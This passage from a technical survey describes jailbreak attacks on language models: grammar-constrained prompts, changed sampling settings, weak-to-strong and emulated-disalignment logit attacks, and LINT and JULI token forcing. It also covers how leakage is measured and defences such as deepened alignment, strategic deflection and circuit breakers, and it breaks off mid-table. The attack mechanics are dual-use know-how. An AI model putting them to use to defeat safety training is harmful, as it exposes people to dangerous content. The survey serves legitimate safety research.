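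If a grammar allowed only D and E at some position, D's probability would rise from 1.5% to 88%. If it allowed only D, the model would have to write D. A grammar can therefore have the same effect as prefix continuation, even on an interface that doesn't accept prefixes.

In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks of this kind. The simpler one puts the harmful request and a compliant opening into the output format and keeps the prompt innocuous. It succeeded on 95.8% to 100% of AdvBench requests across nine models, even though a filter checked the prompts. When a second filter also checked the format, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 100% to 3.4%.

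The stronger attack divides the request between the prompt and the format so that neither part looks harmful alone. Its success rate across five sets of requests averaged 94.3% on GPT-5 and 99.5% on Gemini-2.5-Pro. It still succeeded on 75.8% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4o when a filter examined both parts together. The model has to reassemble the request, so some of the success probably comes from the disguise, as in a prompt attack, rather than from the restriction on tokens.

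### Changing the sampling settings

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could get past some refusals by changing only how the decoder samples. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and looser top-k or top-p limits allow tokens that the decoder would otherwise exclude. The attacker tries a range of settings and keeps the best result. This requires a way to recognize a successful answer and control over the sampling settings, which many interfaces allow at least in part.

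*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared its own attack with this method. At the best temperature, the method succeeded on 94.0% of AdvBench requests for Llama-2-13B and 80.3% for Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 gave the larger model's answers an average harm score of 1.75, against 1.00 without any attack, so many of the successes must have contained little that was harmful.

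One likely reason is that the new setting applies to the whole answer. A flatter distribution helps the attacker at the first token but makes mistakes more common at later positions. If ten positions in a row had the probabilities of the five-token example, the chance of drawing the top token every time would fall from 15% at temperature 1 to 0.3% at temperature 2. Forcing a few chosen tokens avoids these extra mistakes.

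The attack also depended on leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. According to Zhao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported no successes when the system prompt was included. Someone running the model privately can leave it out, but a user of a hosted chatbot usually can't. In Howard and colleagues' newer tests at temperature 2, about 92% of sampled responses were still coherent refusals, which also suggests that changing the sampling settings alone is a weak attack on current models.

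### Adding the difference between two models

Zhao and colleagues proposed a more precise correction. The attacker takes two small models, one aligned and one that answers harmful requests, and measures how their predictions differ at each position. Adding that difference to the target's log probabilities pushes a large aligned model in the same direction:

$$\log \tilde{p}_i = \log p_i + \alpha\,(\log u_i - \log s_i) + c$$

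Here p_i is the target's probability for token i, u_i is the small unaligned model's and s_i the small aligned model's. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and c is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. With invented small models and α = 1, the five tokens change like this:

| Token | Target | Small aligned model | Small unaligned model | Target after correction |
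|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refusal) | 82.9% | 80% | 5% | 9% |
| B (refusal) | 11.2% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| C (either) | 4.1% | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| D (answer) | 1.5% | 3% | 65% | 54% |
| E (nonsense) | 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Because alignment is shallow, the small models' predictions rarely differ later in the answer. The correction then shrinks towards zero, and the large model generates most of the text by itself. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as an automated variant of supplying an opening.

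The main test used Llama-2-70B with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, and success on AdvBench rose from 0.2% to 99.2%. The small unaligned model could already answer 96.5% of the requests alone, but drawing on the large model's knowledge gave the attacker better answers. GPT-4 gave the large model's answers an average harm score of 4.07, against 3.47 for the small model's.

Obtaining the unaligned small model takes most of the work. When Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary base model instead of one retrained to comply, the attack's success rate fell to 35.7%. The attack also needs the target's log probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and its simplest form requires all three models to share that vocabulary. In practice, these requirements limit the attack to open-weight targets.

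*Emulated Disalignment* (2024) removes the need for retraining. It uses the base and aligned versions of a single model and starts from the base version. As Wang and colleagues write it in their overview of earlier attacks, in slightly different symbols,

$$\log \tilde{p}_i = \log b_i + \lambda\,(\log b_i - \log a_i) + c$$

where b_i is the base version's probability, a_i is the aligned version's, and λ is the strength. The formula reverses what safety training did and applies the reversal to a model that never had the training. If the base version gives A to E probabilities of 10%, 10%, 30%, 45% and 5%, and the aligned version gives them the usual values, then D rises from 45% to 79% with λ = 1.

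Stronger safety training makes the reversal stronger. If the aligned version gave D only 0.15%, one tenth as much as before, and gave A the difference, D would rise to about 97%. *Emulated Disalignment* found the same pattern in a series of models aligned to different degrees. The safer the aligned model was, the more harmful the combined output was, as scored by a separate model trained on human preferences. The pattern broke down for the most heavily aligned models, where the method did much worse than directly training a model to be harmful. In the example, the nonsense token E also rises, from 5% to 7%, because dividing by very small probabilities magnifies differences unrelated to safety.

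The finding applies only when the attacker has both the base version and the safety-trained version. An attacker with the base version already has a model that was never trained to refuse. The finding doesn't mean that safety training makes a model more dangerous to release without its base version.

### What a ranking adds to a good opening

If one short text can take Kimi K3.1 Pro from 0.3% to 99.4%, a ranking seems hardly necessary. The tests that Wang and colleagues ran for the JULI paper allow a comparison on other models. Their baseline was one short, agreeable opening, the same for every request. These are the average Info Scores on AdvBench, with JULI using the target's weights:

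| Model | No attack | Plain opening | Weak-to-strong | Emulated disalignment | LINT | JULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.04 | 1.74 | 0.56 | 1.84 | 2.22 | 3.50 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 2.99 | 2.16 | 3.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 3.02 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.14 | 2.02 | 2.62 | 0.60 | 3.13 | 3.73 |

On Llama-2-7B, the plain opening came within half a point of LINT's score. On the two Llama 3 models, it did not raise the score, while LINT raised it by nearly two points and JULI by more than three. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused little to begin with. With top-5 log probabilities, JULI scored almost two points above the plain opening on Gemini-2.5-Pro, but less than half a point above it on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

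The most natural explanation is that a fixed opening gets the model past only the first point where it could refuse. If the model then continues with the answer, using the token rankings adds little. If it goes back to refusing, LINT and JULI can intervene again, but a fixed opening can't. The results for Llama 3 would fit a model that has learned to recover from an agreeable start.

The wording of the opening also matters, but the evidence conflicts. Li, Liu and colleagues added an agreeable opening to requests from another test set, JailbreakBench. On Llama-3-8B, an opening written for the request raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 41.6%. On Llama-2-7B the share rose only from 0% to 9%, which reverses the order of the two models in the JULI table. The two papers also disagree about GCG on Llama-3-8B, which succeeded on 98% of requests in one and had practically no effect in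 the other. The tests evidently differ too much in their requests, judges and probably the exact placement of the text for either paper to establish which model is more susceptible to a supplied opening.

The success rate of one weak opening is also a poor guide to how well a better one could work. Zhao and colleagues justify their more elaborate attack partly by citing a 33% success rate for forcing Llama 2 to start agreeably. That figure comes from the one-word version in the ProMan experiments, and a slightly longer opening more than doubled it. Wang and colleagues found that a longer opening gave slightly less harmful results than a short one, so length alone doesn't determine how well an opening works. In the tests by Struppek and colleagues, the best three types of opening averaged 67% to 74%, compared with 19.6% for general agreement.

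The other two attacks in the table look less reliable than their inventors' results suggest. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which had succeeded on 99% of requests in its original tests, barely changed the scores of two of the Llama models. The targets in those tests were much larger, and the rerun on Llama-3-8B used a pair of 1-billion-parameter models, which may have been a poor source of corrections. Emulated disalignment did well on Llama 3 but made Qwen2.5-1.5B less harmful than it was with no attack. The difference between Qwen's base and aligned versions may include too much that is unrelated to refusal, though Wang and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

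A ranking therefore helps most where the attacker lacks a good opening or the model goes back to refusing. It supplies candidates that suit the particular request, so nobody has to invent them. A second language model can provide some of the same help, as the jump from 36.5% to 85.3% on Gemini 2.0 Pro shows. On Kimi K3.1 Pro, where a single text already works almost every time, a ranking could at most improve the quality of the answers. Openings also require fewer calls, since a finished one needs a single call per answer, whereas JULI makes a call for every token.

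## How leakage is measured and how far the numbers can be trusted

Each paper has its own way of deciding which answers count as harmful, and that choice can change which attack looks strongest. Conflicting results like those for GCG on Llama-3-8B may come from this difference rather than from the attack or the model.

### Judging a single answer

The simplest method counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so it makes the same mistakes as the word filter in the LINT tests. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* compared a list of 47 phrases, some typical of refusal and some of compliance, with a model judge's verdicts on finished answers. It measured the chance that the list scores a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The list scored 0.73 for attacks spread over several conversation turns, 0.54 for GCG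 and 0.50 for DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in nested fictional scenes.

A model judge is a language model that reads the request and the answer together and returns a verdict or a score, whereas a toxicity classifier does not check how well a text answers the request. People can judge answers more carefully, but they are slow, and few of them can check technical instructions.

In the same paper, three automatic judges scored one set of 720 answers. The attack success rate was 33.3% with HarmBench's classifier, 39.6% with Llama-Guard and 42.9% with GPT-4o. The choice of judge alone changed the rate by almost ten percentage points.

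Two of the paper's authors then labelled 240 answers, deliberately including many on which the judges had disagreed. Their final labels were 74 safe, 58 harmful and 108 ambiguous or only partly compliant. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times, Llama-Guard 102 times and HarmBench 88 times. Calling every answer safe would have matched 74 times. Hard cases were over-represented, so the judges probably do better on a normal sample. The 108 unclear answers are the bigger problem, because a yes-or-no judge has to label each one either safe or harmful.

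### Why LINT's toxicity rate is 100%

Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute LINT's 100% toxicity rate to its procedure, which keeps only text that the target model has labelled toxic. The two automatic classifiers, GPT-4 and a smaller specialized model, therefore score only answers that have passed a similar test.

Any attack that uses a judge during its search will, to some degree, select answers that the judge wrongly accepts. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of useless answers, an attack that tries up to 50 useless answers and stops at the first one accepted will be counted as successful 64% of the time. Scoring the results with a second judge helps only if the second judge makes different mistakes.

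Human readers rejected 20 of LINT's first-round answers, all of which the classifiers had approved. The classifiers' test was easier to pass. One of the paper's examples of a low-quality answer takes money laundering literally and gives advice on stains and wash cycles. Zhang and colleagues say that safety tests typically count such answers as toxic too.

### The human check behind the 92%

The raters made three yes-or-no judgments about each answer: whether it matched the meaning of any of the 50 sample answers the competition supplied for that request, whether it complied throughout without any refusal, and whether it was free of confusing context. At least two raters read each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The work took more than 160 hours.

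All four raters had co-written the paper, because an ethics board would not allow outside participants to see the toxic content. The conference's reviewers warned that relying on them could make the method look stronger than it is, and asked for a fuller account of the study.

To limit the bias, Zhang and colleagues mixed 39 groups of answers, including sample harmful answers, failed jailbreaks and harmless text, and replaced the name of each attack with a code. They also planted answers with known labels to check that raters were paying attention. Two sets of ratings failed this check, and the raters redid them. Even with the codes, a rater who knew both attacks would often have recognized GPTFuzzer by its role-play and GCG by its unfinished answers.

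The raters disagreed 87 times:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Slips, such as typing errors in the rating program | 59 |
| Relevance of a jailbreak answer whose harmful part a rater had missed | 9 |
| Completeness of a LINT answer with an ambiguous last sentence | 19 |

The paper doesn't give the total number of answers rated. If each group held about 50, there were nearly 2,000, and the raters disagreed on fewer than 5% of them. That would suggest the three questions were clear. It would be little evidence that the ratings were unbiased, since the two raters are authors and could agree because both want the method to work.

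### Agreement with people in the JULI study

Wang and colleagues checked their judges against people more directly. Two of the authors scored 120 answers by hand, half from three models under no attack and half from the same models under JULI. They then compared the human scores with the Harmful Score, their own Info Score, and the scores of a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer.

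One of their measures is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

| Compared with human scores | Correlation (Pearson) | Cohen's kappa | Mean score |
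|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.46 | 0.02 | 3.22 |
| Harmful Score | 0.81 | 0.20 | 2.88 |
| Info Score | 0.82 | 0.53 | 1.88 |
| One human rater against the other | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.48 |

By kappa, the Info Score agrees with human raters almost as well as they agree with each other, and the usual Harmful Score does far worse. But the two scores correlate with human judgment almost equally well. The difference in kappa probably comes partly from where the scales start. The Harmful Score starts at 1 and the Info Score at 0, and their means differ by exactly one point. Basic kappa counts only exact matches. If the human raters also started at 0, as their low mean suggests, the Harmful Score would have disagreed with them on every plain refusal while still ranking the answers in much the same order.

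The choice between the two scores still matters for comparing attacks. These are the results on Llama-3-8B, with JULI using the model's weights:

| Attack | Reward model | Harmful Score | Info Score | Harmful minus Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 1.40 | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| FLIP | 3.54 | 2.87 | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| LINT | 2.63 | 3.77 | 2.25 | 1.52 |
| Emulated disalignment | 4.39 | 4.10 | 3.02 | 1.08 |
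| JULI | 4.33 | 4.57 | 3.44 | 1.13 |

If the starting values account for one point of the difference, the Info Score is lower by a further point for FLIP, half a point for LINT and very little for JULI. These deductions may be fair, since an answer can agree to help and then contain little. But none of the 120 hand-scored answers came from FLIP or LINT, so the study doesn't show that people would make the same deductions. The reward model scores FLIP well above LINT and emulated disalignment slightly above JULI.

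Comparisons between attacks are safest within one paper and under one judge, and even then, a different judge can rank the attacks differently. LINT's 92% can't be compared directly with JULI's 4.19 out of 5 because the two papers' scores have no common scale.

### Whether the answers are correct

A judge can't easily tell whether a fluent answer is true. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, attacked the models, and marked the answers that came out. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

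$$\text{tax} = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0}$$

In this formula, a_0 is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and a_1 is its accuracy under attack, excluding questions it still refused.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the context around the request, its accuracy fell by about 91%, to about 8%. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing reduced accuracy only slightly, as did filling the prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant complies.

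The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusal behaviour by rewording mathematics problems to mention subjects such as weapons until the model refused them. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, obtained answers in more than 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with problems reworded to mention harmless subjects such as unicorns. Across the eight attacks studied, the success rate did not predict the tax. The tax was about as high on the largest version of Llama 3.1 as on the smallest, and harder problems did not consistently raise it.

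None of the eight attacks forces the model to output particular tokens. LINT leaves the request unchanged and lets the model choose nearly every token, which suggests that it reduces accuracy only slightly. But it selects sentences because they sound compliant, whether or not they are true. Struppek and colleagues made the nearest measurement, by supplying the openings of models' responses. Openings that skipped GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning greatly reduced its accuracy in mathematics, while the Qwen3-Next models lost little accuracy.

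LINT's human check is inconclusive because the raters compared answers with samples rather than testing them. An answer with the right general meaning but a wrong quantity could have passed.

How much this matters depends on how well the attacker can judge the answers. Zhang and colleagues intend their one-round rate to describe someone who can't evaluate an answer and uses the first, and their five-round rate to describe someone who can pick the best of five. Anyone can tell whether a scam message sounds convincing, but picking the one correct set of technical instructions out of five would take much of the knowledge that the attacker lacks.

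### Forced choices and ranks as a test of safety training

Developers can also run these attacks on their own models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this measures resistance more finely than a success rate does, because safety training is stronger the more tokens LINT has to force and the lower those tokens rank.

The mean number of forced choices is misleading if researchers calculate it from successful attacks only. On Llama-2-70B, a limit of five candidates made LINT fail on nearly every request, yet the mean stayed at 2.4. Reporting the share of requests on which the attack succeeds after one forced choice, after two, and so on, with failures included, would be more informative.

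The lowest rank can overstate how far down the list an attacker has to look, because LINT takes the best-scoring candidate even if a usable one ranks higher. A developer would want the rank of the first usable candidate, which means testing candidates from the top down. Ranks also don't show probabilities, so a token in tenth place may have a probability of 5% or one in a million.

### The probability of any harmful answer

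In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin and colleagues test for the existence of at least one harmful response that is more probable than a threshold. Any particular long response is improbable, so the threshold falls with length:

$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon L_n$$

The researchers use harmless prompts to estimate L_n, the average probability of the first n tokens of ordinary responses. ε sets how far below L_n the probability of a harmful response may fall. Their program, BOA, first samples ten responses. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations, starting with the branches that a judge model rates most promising. It stops when it finds a harmful response, runs out of branches to search, or reaches ten minutes without a result.

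With ε at 0.0001 and 128 harmful requests, BOA found a harmful response for 24.2% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 13.3% on Llama 3.1 70B. Plain sampling with a matching budget found one for 11.7% and 10.9%. But BOA's search ran out of time on 69.5% of requests for the smaller model and 41.4% for the larger. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 94% for the smaller model and 13% to 55% for the larger, so the test doesn't establish which is safer.

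The sampling method changed the results far more. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 24% under the default top-p sampling to more than 90% under top-k sampling, even with k = 5. In the five-token example from the first section, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only A and B, which together have 94.1% of the probability and both begin refusals. Top-k sampling with k = 5 also keeps D, however improbable it is. A developer who tests a model only under its default settings may therefore miss leakage that occurs under others. In BOA's tests, 30 of the 128 requests produced harmful content under slightly different settings but not under the defaults.

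BOA looks for one sufficiently probable response. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the total probability of all harmful answers to a request, by sampling K answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} h(y_k)\,\frac{P(y_k)}{Q(y_k)}$$

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the answer's probabilities under the original model and the unsafe one. Suppose 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times more probable under the unsafe model. The estimate is then 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure that reliably. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even with no attempt at an attack, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence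 about another.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) compared tests with one to five answers per request. It warns that single answers become more misleading as harmful answers become rarer, so testing each request only once is least reliable for the safest models.

A test set also contains far fewer requests than a public model receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst case at that scale. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. Under the rule they fit, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 0.0001 and the riskiest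 in 1,000 has 0.001. The negative logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast is then about 0.006 for 10,000 requests and about 0.02 for 100,000.

In tests on two Claude models and their base versions, Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 requests to forecast results for as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They depend on future requests resembling the test requests, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals.

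Most of these probabilities assume that the model chooses its own tokens, so they do not apply when an attacker forces tokens. In the earlier example, an answer with a chance of one in 20 million took three forced choices. A model could therefore do very well on such a forecast and badly under LINT. Jones and colleagues also use a measure that is closer to forcing, the probability of a key word in a harmful answer given all the words before it. This takes little computation but, as they note, it assumes an attacker who can supply those earlier words.

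### What an outside auditor can see

Developers can read every logit of their own models, but outside auditors of commercial models usually get a short list at best. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* shows how much this difference in access matters for one monitoring method. At each token, the method averages the logits of the ten highest-scoring compliance words on a fixed list and subtracts the same average for refusal words. A positive result means that the model leans towards compliance.

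With full logits, the measure's average over the first five tokens ranked a random successful attack above a random failed one 77% of the time, across four models and three types of attack. The measure also showed that, even among attacks with similar success rates, some make the model lean towards compliance before it has written anything, while others do so mainly during the answer.

The researchers then simulated shorter lists on Llama-3.1-8B. With a top-20 list, which contained at most about 3% of the refusal or compliance words, the measure had almost no correlation with the full version and pointed in the right direction only 52% to 58% of the time. Even a top-200 list contained at most 11% of either group. An auditor with an ordinary interface would learn almost nothing from this measure. But the result covers one small model and one fixed list of words, and a measure built for short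 lists might do better.

### Whether the leak is a security threat

The reviewers who accepted the LINT paper doubted that jailbreaks are a security threat. In a summary printed with the paper, they point out that a web search takes about 30 seconds, while building a working jailbreak takes at least several hours. They ask why an attacker would use a jailbreak to get the same content, and they expect jailbreaks to require more expertise as safety training improves.

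Zhang and colleagues answer that a model without refusals makes attackers more productive because it can summarize and combine harmful material and write deceptive messages. They cite a Microsoft report that state-backed groups already use language models to manipulate people and look for security weaknesses. They describe their contribution as mainly technical and leave the wider question to the research community.

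The objection is most convincing for facts that anyone can look up. By a rough count, 28 of LINT's 50 test requests are for instructions, and the other 22 are for writing or arguments, such as a scam script or a false health claim. A search engine doesn't write a message for a particular victim. But an attacker who only needs passable text may not need to break a well-defended model, because a base model that wasn't trained to refuse could write it.

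The comparison of hours with seconds also counts the time spent building an attack as if every request required it. Once built, LINT took about 200 seconds per request on Llama-2-70B. Jailbreaks have not all become harder either, since supplying one short opening for the model's answer can still get past the refusals of a recent open-weight model.

The objection should weaken further as models improve. A search returns pages that the attacker still has to understand, whereas a capable model can fit the material to a particular situation, answer follow-up questions and find mistakes in a failed attempt. JULI obtained more harmful answers from Gemini-2.5-Pro than from the smaller Flash model.

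The jailbreak tax reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Before any attack, Llama 3.1 405B answered 82.8% of the biology questions correctly and the 8B version answered 69.5%. A 10% tax on both would lower those scores to 74.5% and 62.6%.

The LINT paper doesn't compare attackers who use a forced model with attackers who have only a search engine, so it can't show how much the attack adds. As a step towards measuring this on genuinely harmful tasks, Nikolić and colleagues propose that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, so that researchers can measure how much of the original ability survives an attack.

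## Training models so that forced answers are harmless

Forcing tokens helps an attacker only if the model's ranking then leads to a usable harmful answer. Developers can train a model so that forced tokens lead to other outcomes, such as a refusal, a harmless answer, incoherent text or a gap in the model's knowledge. This protection is part of the weights, so every downloaded copy has it. But anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out protections that run alongside the model. One example is *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026), which restores weakened refusals by adjusting the model's internal states while it writes.

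### Deepened alignment

Qi and colleagues describe the weakness of shallow alignment in terms of probabilities. If h is a harmful answer to request x and h₁ is its first token, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token, h₁, times the probability of the rest given h₁. Safety training can make this product zero by making only the first probability zero. If the second stays at 1, anyone who forces the model to start with h₁ gets the rest of the answer.

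Deepened alignment lowers the second factor. The researchers cut a harmful answer off after its first k tokens and train the model to continue with a refusal, r. They also train it on ordinary requests, x′, paired with its own earlier answers, y′, so that its normal behaviour stays the same:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

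The number α sets the balance between the two parts. In half of the safety examples, k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the rest, k is between 1 and 100, and the text reads oddly because harmful content breaks off and a refusal follows without any transition. The researchers had to construct these examples artificially.

Qi and colleagues applied this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after the training. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful requests.

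| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening of 5 tokens, HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening of 40 tokens, HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training made the model slightly less helpful. In a test of general helpfulness, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

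The supplied openings were all well within the 100 tokens the training covered. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tried 500-token openings on a version of Gemma-2-9B with deepened alignment. That version refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. They conclude that this kind of training mainly makes the model fail later in the answer.

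Newer training methods try to extend safety further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that its method's total suppression of unsafe tokens over the first 128 positions was about three times as high as under standard preference training. The paper credits this for the models' better resistance to supplied openings. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning. Half of its training examples start with misleading reasoning, which is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones, and the model must learn to override it. The paper generates its training and test openings in the same way, so its tests are weak evidence about other kinds of opening.

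### Suppressing the later refusal

Deepened alignment makes refusal tokens likely at many positions, but an attacker who controls decoding can block them at every one of those positions. Suppose a forced answer has reached a point where token R would return to refusal, while X and Y would continue the answer in different words. With invented numbers:

| Token | Ordinary alignment | Deepened alignment | Deepened alignment, R barred |
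|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| X | 60% | 1.2% | 61% |
| Y | 38% | 0.8% | 39% |

The training objective rewards R and treats X and Y alike. If X and Y lose probability in the same proportion, barring R restores their original odds relative to each other, and the model continues as it would have without the extra training. Even when R is allowed, X ranks second, so an attacker who sees a short list of the top tokens can find it immediately.

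Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) make and test this argument in *Strategic Deflection*. Their attack forces an agreeable opening and then penalizes a long list of refusal words throughout the answer. It succeeded on 92.6% of AdvBench requests with the ordinary Llama-2-7B and on 59.4% with a version with deepened alignment. When Qi and colleagues tested such a model, supplying an opening without suppressing refusals succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. The two studies used different requests and judges, but suppressing the later refusals probably accounts for most of the gap between 4.5% and 59.4%.

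The same weakness is even clearer with JULI, an attack that can correct every token. Wang and colleagues ran it with full access on Llama-2-7B with deepened alignment. The defence reduced the Info Score of a plain agreeable opening on AdvBench from 1.74 to 0.00, but JULI scored 3.98, slightly more than its 3.50 on the ordinary model.

Wang and colleagues did not run LINT on this model. LINT searches again whenever a model returns to refusal, so if the model began to refuse at the start of each of ten sentences, LINT would need ten searches instead of about three. Forcing that many tokens might also make the answers worse, as Zhang and colleagues expect. Deepened alignment could be more effective on an interface with only five candidates, because different wordings of a refusal might fill the whole list.

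### Strategic deflection

A refusal is easy to suppress partly because it uses recognizable words. Rachidy and colleagues therefore train models to respond to a forced opening with a safe answer to a related, harmless question. In an earlier example, a model must not reveal the endings of mystery stories. With this training, it still refuses when asked directly, but if an attacker forces it to start agreeably, it goes on to explain how mystery writers plan their endings. The answer sounds cooperative and contains no refusal for the attacker to block.

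The training data started from the 100 harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a harmless question on the same subject, and a Mistral model wrote answers to both versions. Both answers in a pair began with the same agreeable phrase, and using 34 such phrases gave 3,400 pairs.

The training method is called contrastive preference optimization (CPO). Its loss has two parts:

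$$L = L_{\text{prefer}} + \lambda L_{\text{NLL}}$$

$$L_{\text{prefer}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid p) - \beta \log P_\theta(y^- \mid p)\right)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{NLL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid p)\right]$$

Here p is the harmful request, y⁺ the safe answer and y⁻ the harmful one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are fixed weights. With β = 0.1, the preference loss is 0.13 if the safe answer's log probability is 20 higher than the harmful one's, and 2.13 if it is 20 lower. The second part of the loss makes the safe answer more likely in absolute terms.

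Using the same opening in both answers has a useful effect. If a is the shared phrase, and s and h are the safe and harmful text after it, the probability of a cancels out:

$$\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid p) - \log P_\theta(y^- \mid p) = \log P_\theta(s \mid p, a) - \log P_\theta(h \mid p, a)$$

The preference term therefore trains only what the model writes after an agreeable opening, which is the situation that forcing creates. The opening doesn't cancel in the second term, so training also makes it more likely. This may be why Llama-3.2-3B used explicit refusal language in 85.6% of its answers to direct harmful requests after training, down from 95.8%. Its rate of harmful answers to those requests still fell, from 6.2% to zero.

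Rachidy and colleagues tested three models with their combined attack, using Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge:

| Model | Original | Deepened alignment | Strategic deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | not tested | 13.1% |

Scores on four short tests of general ability changed little, but on Llama-2-7B the attack still succeeded on more than a third of the requests.

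Training Llama-3.2-3B on the same data with direct preference optimization, a related method, left the attack with a success rate of 72.6%, compared with 8.5% for CPO. Models trained with either method preferred the safe answers in pairs they had not trained on. A likely explanation for the difference is that direct preference optimization rewards a model only for widening the gap in likelihood between the two answers, relative to the original model. The model can do this by making the harmful answer less likely, without making the safe one likely enough to be written. CPO's second term prevents this. Rachidy and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the settings they used for both methods may have suited CPO better.

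The attack in these tests used the same opening and the same list of penalized words for every request, and the opening closely resembled one of the phrases from training. It never compared alternative continuations, so the low success rates apply to an attacker who doesn't search. LINT would treat a deflected answer as one that had drifted to harmless text, cut off the harmless part and search for another candidate. Training makes harmful continuations less likely, but one might still remain among several hundred candidates. However, a deflected sentence sounds compliant, so the program that LINT uses to choose sentences might wrongly select it.

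The attack was also crude. It penalized ordinary words such as "because" and "should", and the attacked answers printed in the paper are full of spelling mistakes. A more selective attack might work better.

A related answer can also be useful to an attacker. One of the paper's examples replaces a request about stealing from museums with a question about how museums protect their collections. A judge will normally rate the answer to that question as safe, even though it might help a thief.

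### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the internal states from which a model computes its ranking. During training, a program compares these states with those of the original model on the same text. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = a\,\max\left(0, \cos(s_{\text{new}}(x_h), s_{\text{old}}(x_h))\right) + b\,\lVert s_{\text{new}}(x_r) - s_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert$$

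Here x_h is harmful text, x_r is ordinary text, s is the internal state, and a and b are weights. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term pushes the states for harmful text away from their original direction, and the second keeps the states for ordinary text where they were.

An attacker can still force the first tokens of a harmful answer. But training has changed the internal states from which the model predicted the next ones, so the text tends to become incoherent. Blocking refusal words doesn't help the attacker, because the defence doesn't depend on a refusal.

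Wang and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. The table compares the Info Scores on AdvBench with those of the ordinary model:

| Attack | Ordinary model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.41 |
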